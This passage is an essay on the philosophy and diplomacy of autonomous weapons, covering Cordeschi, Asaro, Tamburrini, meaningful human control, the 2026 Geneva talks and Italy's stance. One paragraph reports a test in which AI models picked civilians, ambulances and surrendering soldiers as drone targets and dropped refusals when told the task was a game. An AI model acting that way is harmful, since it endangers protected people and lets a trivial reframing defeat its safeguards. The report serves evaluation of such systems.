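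The dispute affects what people should fear from a weapon. If a torpedo has a purpose of its own, the danger is that its makers have given it the wrong one, as in Wiener's stories about wishes. If the purpose belongs to the people who build, launch and interpret the torpedo, an investigation has to include them. The second view resembles Samuel's answer to Wiener, that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. Samuel found this reassuring, but Asaro does not.

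Asaro's alternative comes from second-order cybernetics, which counts the observer or designer as part of the system. The physicist Heinz von Foerster did much to develop it. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro notes that Wiener named the field after the Greek word for a steersman. The early theory explained how a steersman, or a device doing the same job, corrects a ship's course. A second-order theorist would also ask who chose the destination and who decides whether the ship is on course.

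On this view, a system's reliability depends on what people decide it is meant to do and what they count as a failure. If testers record a success whenever a missile destroys the object it was tracking, a Patriot battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft has succeeded. *Machine Failing* independently supports looking beyond the crew and the last few minutes before an accident. It traces military accidents to decisions made years or decades earlier, when armed forces left software to contractors and gave the eventual users little say.

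The same reasoning suggests how even an imperfect ban might be useful, although this step is again a reconstruction. Besides forbidding a finished product, a treaty changes what designers expect to sell, how armies train their crews and what officers are willing to order. If designers and officers are part of the system, a rule that changes their behaviour also changes the system, without anyone having to predict how a particular weapon will act.

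### Where Cordeschi and Asaro disagree

Asaro and Cordeschi agree on much about reliability. Asaro told Inverse that he wanted meaningful human control over the firing of weapons "in each and every attack". He also asked how much information the person choosing the targets has, how many tanks that person is supervising, and how well someone so far away can understand the situation. These questions concern whether the interaction between people and machines works, and Cordeschi considered that interaction inherently unreliable.

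But they draw different lessons from it. For Asaro, poor supervision is a reason to demand better supervision and to forbid weapons that lack it. Cordeschi's argument creates a problem for this demand, because if the interaction is unreliable even at its best, a treaty could require a human decision in every attack and still permit many attacks that nobody has properly understood. Asaro can reply that a poor check is better than none. The invented figures above give him some support, since even the inattentive supervisor stopped two wrongful attacks and might have stopped hundreds in unfamiliar conditions, but the supervisor also prevented correct interceptions.

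Cordeschi and Asaro also differ over the basis for a ban. Cordeschi examined one possible basis, a strong precautionary rule about uncertain harm, and found it weak. In a 2012 article, *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Asaro had already argued for another: a duty, grounded in human rights and humanitarian law, not to delegate the decision to use lethal force to a machine. This duty would apply even if the machine were highly reliable. Cordeschi deliberately left such ethical questions aside, so his criticism of precaution does not apply to Asaro's argument.

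Cordeschi and Asaro do disagree about whether a ban would work, though the answer depends partly on what "work" means. Cordeschi's pessimism is reasonable if a ban must reliably prevent states from having autonomous weapons, given the problems of definition and verification, but Asaro's standard is much easier to meet if a ban only has to make such weapons rarer or less acceptable. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines gives some support to both views. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet legal trade in the mines almost stopped. In 2025, however, five European neighbours of Russia moved to leave the treaty because they feared an attack, which suggests that such a ban may be weakest when states most want the weapon.

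## The argument in Italian robot ethics

In Italy, Cordeschi's doubts about reliability continued mainly in the work of Guglielmo Tamburrini, his co-author in 2005. Few later authors seem to cite the 2013 article, and the only extended discussion of it is probably the reply by Asaro, an American. The memorial issue of *Paradigmi*, for which Cilia and Tamburrini wrote the foreword, deals mostly with other subjects, such as brain simulation, the Turing test and Soviet cybernetics. Asaro's article is the only one in the issue with weapons in its title.

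The clearest direct link is to the 2005 paper, which Marino and Tamburrini cited a year later. After that, it is hard to say how much Tamburrini owed to Cordeschi, because Tamburrini, as a co-author, has an equal claim to their shared ideas. When Tamburrini and the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso later traced the origins of debates about the ethics of robotics, they cited Wiener's books of 1950 and 1964 and did not mention Cordeschi.

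A separate Italian programme also considered military robots. Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist in Genoa, proposed the name "roboethics" in 2002 for the study of ethical questions about designing and using robots. He helped organise the first international symposium on the subject, in Sanremo in January 2004, the year of Cordeschi and Tamburrini's talk in Pavia. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) present robotics as a new and special kind of science. They expected humanoid robots to be working as companions and assistants within decades, and they listed surveillance and military applications among the sensitive issues. Veruggio wanted roboticists to take responsibility for the ethics of their own field, whereas Cordeschi deliberately left ethics aside and asked whether the machines would work. There is no sign that either programme took its argument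 from the other.

### Who answers for a learning robot

In their 2006 paper, Marino and Tamburrini first discuss the limits of testing and then who should answer for harm. People normally answer for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Suppose a household robot learns during its first months in a flat to move quickly along the corridor, and then knocks over a visitor. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have guaranteed that the robot wouldn't learn it, and the owner probably understands the robot even less. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that such machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over them to deserve the blame.

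Marino and Tamburrini replied that the gap appears only if control is the sole ground for responsibility. The law has long made some people pay for harm that they neither intended nor foresaw. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and an employer for an employee's mistake. A legal system could similarly decide in advance that whoever profits from selling learning robots must pay for the accidents. The manufacturer would not have to foresee each accident, and could buy insurance with only a rough idea of how many accidents there would be and what they would cost.

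This answer works well for compensation but poorly for crimes. A government can pay the family of a civilian whom a weapon killed by mistake, but a court cannot convict a commander of a war crime just because the army benefits from the weapon. International criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that an autonomous weapon could leave nobody with the required state of mind. The commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the people who reviewed the weapon could each say that they played a limited part in the decision and that the machine behaved unpredictably. If they are all telling the truth, nobody is criminally liable for an attack that would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen it.

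### Human control as the default

The accountability gap is one of three reasons Amoroso and Tamburrini give for keeping people in control. They also doubt that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war, partly because battlefields change unpredictably and learning systems make mistakes that a person would easily catch. In one experiment they cite, a program correctly recognised a 3D-printed turtle. The experimenters then made a new version with changes that people could not see, and the program classified it as a rifle.

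More recent models make alarming choices even without such tricks. In *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*, Cavalli (2026) describes the results that the San Francisco company Vals published on 17 November 2026 after testing 14 AI models. The models repeatedly picked out civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets in images from drones. They rarely refused, and when one did, telling it that the task was a game nearly always changed its answer. Vals did not test real weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence about military systems.

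Amoroso and Tamburrini's remaining reason is human dignity. Someone attacked by a machine cannot appeal to the decision-maker's humanity, because no person is making the decision.

The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might reduce casualties in each battle, since they could aim more accurately than soldiers and would not need to shoot first to save themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this supports permitting the weapons only under a ceteris paribus condition, that their use changes nothing important outside the battle. But the weapons might start an arms race, make wars easier to begin, or speed up fighting beyond human reactions. Cordeschi and Tamburrini had used the same kind of condition in 2005 to question predictions about a single machine. Here it applies to a prediction about war as a whole, which is even harder to test. The reply therefore weakens the case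 for the weapons but does not establish that they would do more harm than good.

The three reasons together give content to "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's attacks to answer for them. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the person in control must be able to prevent the machine's errors, must be someone whom others can hold to account, and must really make the decisions that affect people's lives. They adapt a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

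| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | Default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Agreed exceptions only |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | Agreed exceptions only |
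| L5 | Selects and attacks, following goals set beforehand | Has no further part | Agreed exceptions only |

The default is stricter than a ban on autonomous weapons, which would cover only L4 and L5. It also excludes L3, where a person has to approve every attack. A likely reason is that people who see only one target can approve it out of habit, whereas people choosing between several have to compare them.

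Exceptions would need international agreement, and the lower level of control would still have to be meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. In general, they would consider what the weapon attacks, where and for how long it operates, and what its software can do.

They find a similar pattern in surgery. The robot ROBODOC mills bone, which is rigid and which engineers can measure accurately, according to a plan made before the operation. STAR, an experimental robot, stitches intestines, whose soft tissue shifts with breathing and blood flow. Both carry out a task under a surgeon's supervision, but STAR's supervisor has to watch more closely. A robot's level on an autonomy scale is therefore only a rough guide to how closely a person must watch it.

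### How this compares with Cordeschi's position

The scheme fits Cordeschi's doubts about full automation. It also avoids some of the problems with a strong precautionary principle, because it can allow a warship's missile defences without first requiring proof that they are safe.

But it relies on people and machines working well together, and Cordeschi thought their interaction was inherently unreliable. A program that always puts the same kind of lorry at the top of its list may in effect be choosing the target, even at L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise the danger of trusting a machine too much, and when discussing surgeons and judges they recommend training to counter it. On Cordeschi's view, such training would not be enough.

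His doubt weakens some of their reasons more than others. If people are poor at catching a machine's errors, human control is a weak safeguard against those errors. Human control can still help with accountability, because a commander who picked a target from a list cannot claim that nobody picked it. But an army could also blame an operator who had ten seconds to choose between targets that only the machine had examined.

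Tamburrini also differed from Cordeschi on prohibition. In a 2016 chapter, "On Banning Autonomous Weapons Systems", he argued for a ban, largely because of the wider consequences for peace and security. The later default rule is a prohibition with exceptions, so inspectors would probably find it about as hard to verify as a ban.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

In *Le implicazioni etico-giuridiche delle nuove tecnologie robotiche e informatiche in campo militare*, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask whether existing law can govern armed drones, cyber weapons and autonomous weapons. They conclude that existing law is a sound starting point but sometimes needs to change. Governments were still divided over much the same question when they met in Geneva in November 2026.

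They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Their group of experts had agreed on some common elements in early September. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, the experts confirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that human control and judgement matter, but accepted that control may be indirect and may consist of measures taken before the weapon is used. This standard is much looser than Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, since a commander could perhaps meet it by limiting the area and duration of a mission at L5.

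Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

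Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording. On the last night, the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around 2 a.m. the draft still said that states would "negotiate" this instrument and that it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

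The states finally gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument by consensus. The experts must recommend its legal form, which could be a sixth protocol, in time for a meeting in 2028. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are defensible, since the states commissioned an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding.

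### Italy's position

Italy supports a binding sixth protocol and repeated its support at the conference, though it was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. The Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament calls its policy a "two-tier approach", under which states would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Cavalli, relying on a provisional count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, writes that Italy wanted to finish negotiations within a year. The mission does not mention this deadline in its overview.

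Some of Italy's reasoning resembles Cordeschi and Tamburrini's. In a March 2026 statement to the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Italian mission said that people cannot always anticipate all of a weapon's effects, particularly those with outside causes. It also supported requiring human intervention when a mission's parameters change significantly, and noted that this would limit systems that keep learning after activation and alter their own instructions. The statement does not cite Cordeschi or any other philosopher, and diplomats could easily have reached these views through the law of war.

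Cordeschi and Tamburrini treated the limits of prediction as a reason to doubt the machine. Italy, however, wanted the proposed rules to acknowledge those limits, which would probably make it harder to call a weapon unlawful because of effects nobody could have foreseen. The Italian mission also worried that wording about manufacture, stockpiling and training could hold back research.

The Italian government presented a defence bill in September 2026 that covers uncrewed aircraft and ships under "remote or autonomous" control. Cavalli thinks the bill contradicts Italy's position in Geneva. Its wording alone does not prove this, because a drone can steer itself while a person chooses its targets. But Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence exempts the armed forces' national defence activities, and the European Union's AI Act exempts exclusively military systems, so neither would make up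 for a lack of rules on targets in the bill. Three opposition senators have proposed amendments to exclude weapons that select and strike targets without meaningful human control. Italy could adopt such a rule without waiting for agreement in Geneva.

### Is a ban practicable?

The November outcome gives Cordeschi's pessimism some support. The states that wanted binding rules were asking only for talks, and many, like Italy, favoured a mixture of prohibitions and limits. If a few military powers can block even talks, a complete ban has little chance under the convention for now. But the obstacle in Geneva was political opposition combined with the consensus rule, so the outcome does not show whether inspectors could verify a ban or how reliable the weapons are.

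The need for consensus has not always prevented bans. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into wide use. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because the category covers a much broader range of machines and major powers are already investing in them.

Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Many states were dissatisfied with the convention's 1996 rules on mines, which helped start the process that led to the separate landmine treaty a year later. A treaty made this way could have stricter rules, since no opponent could veto the text. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.
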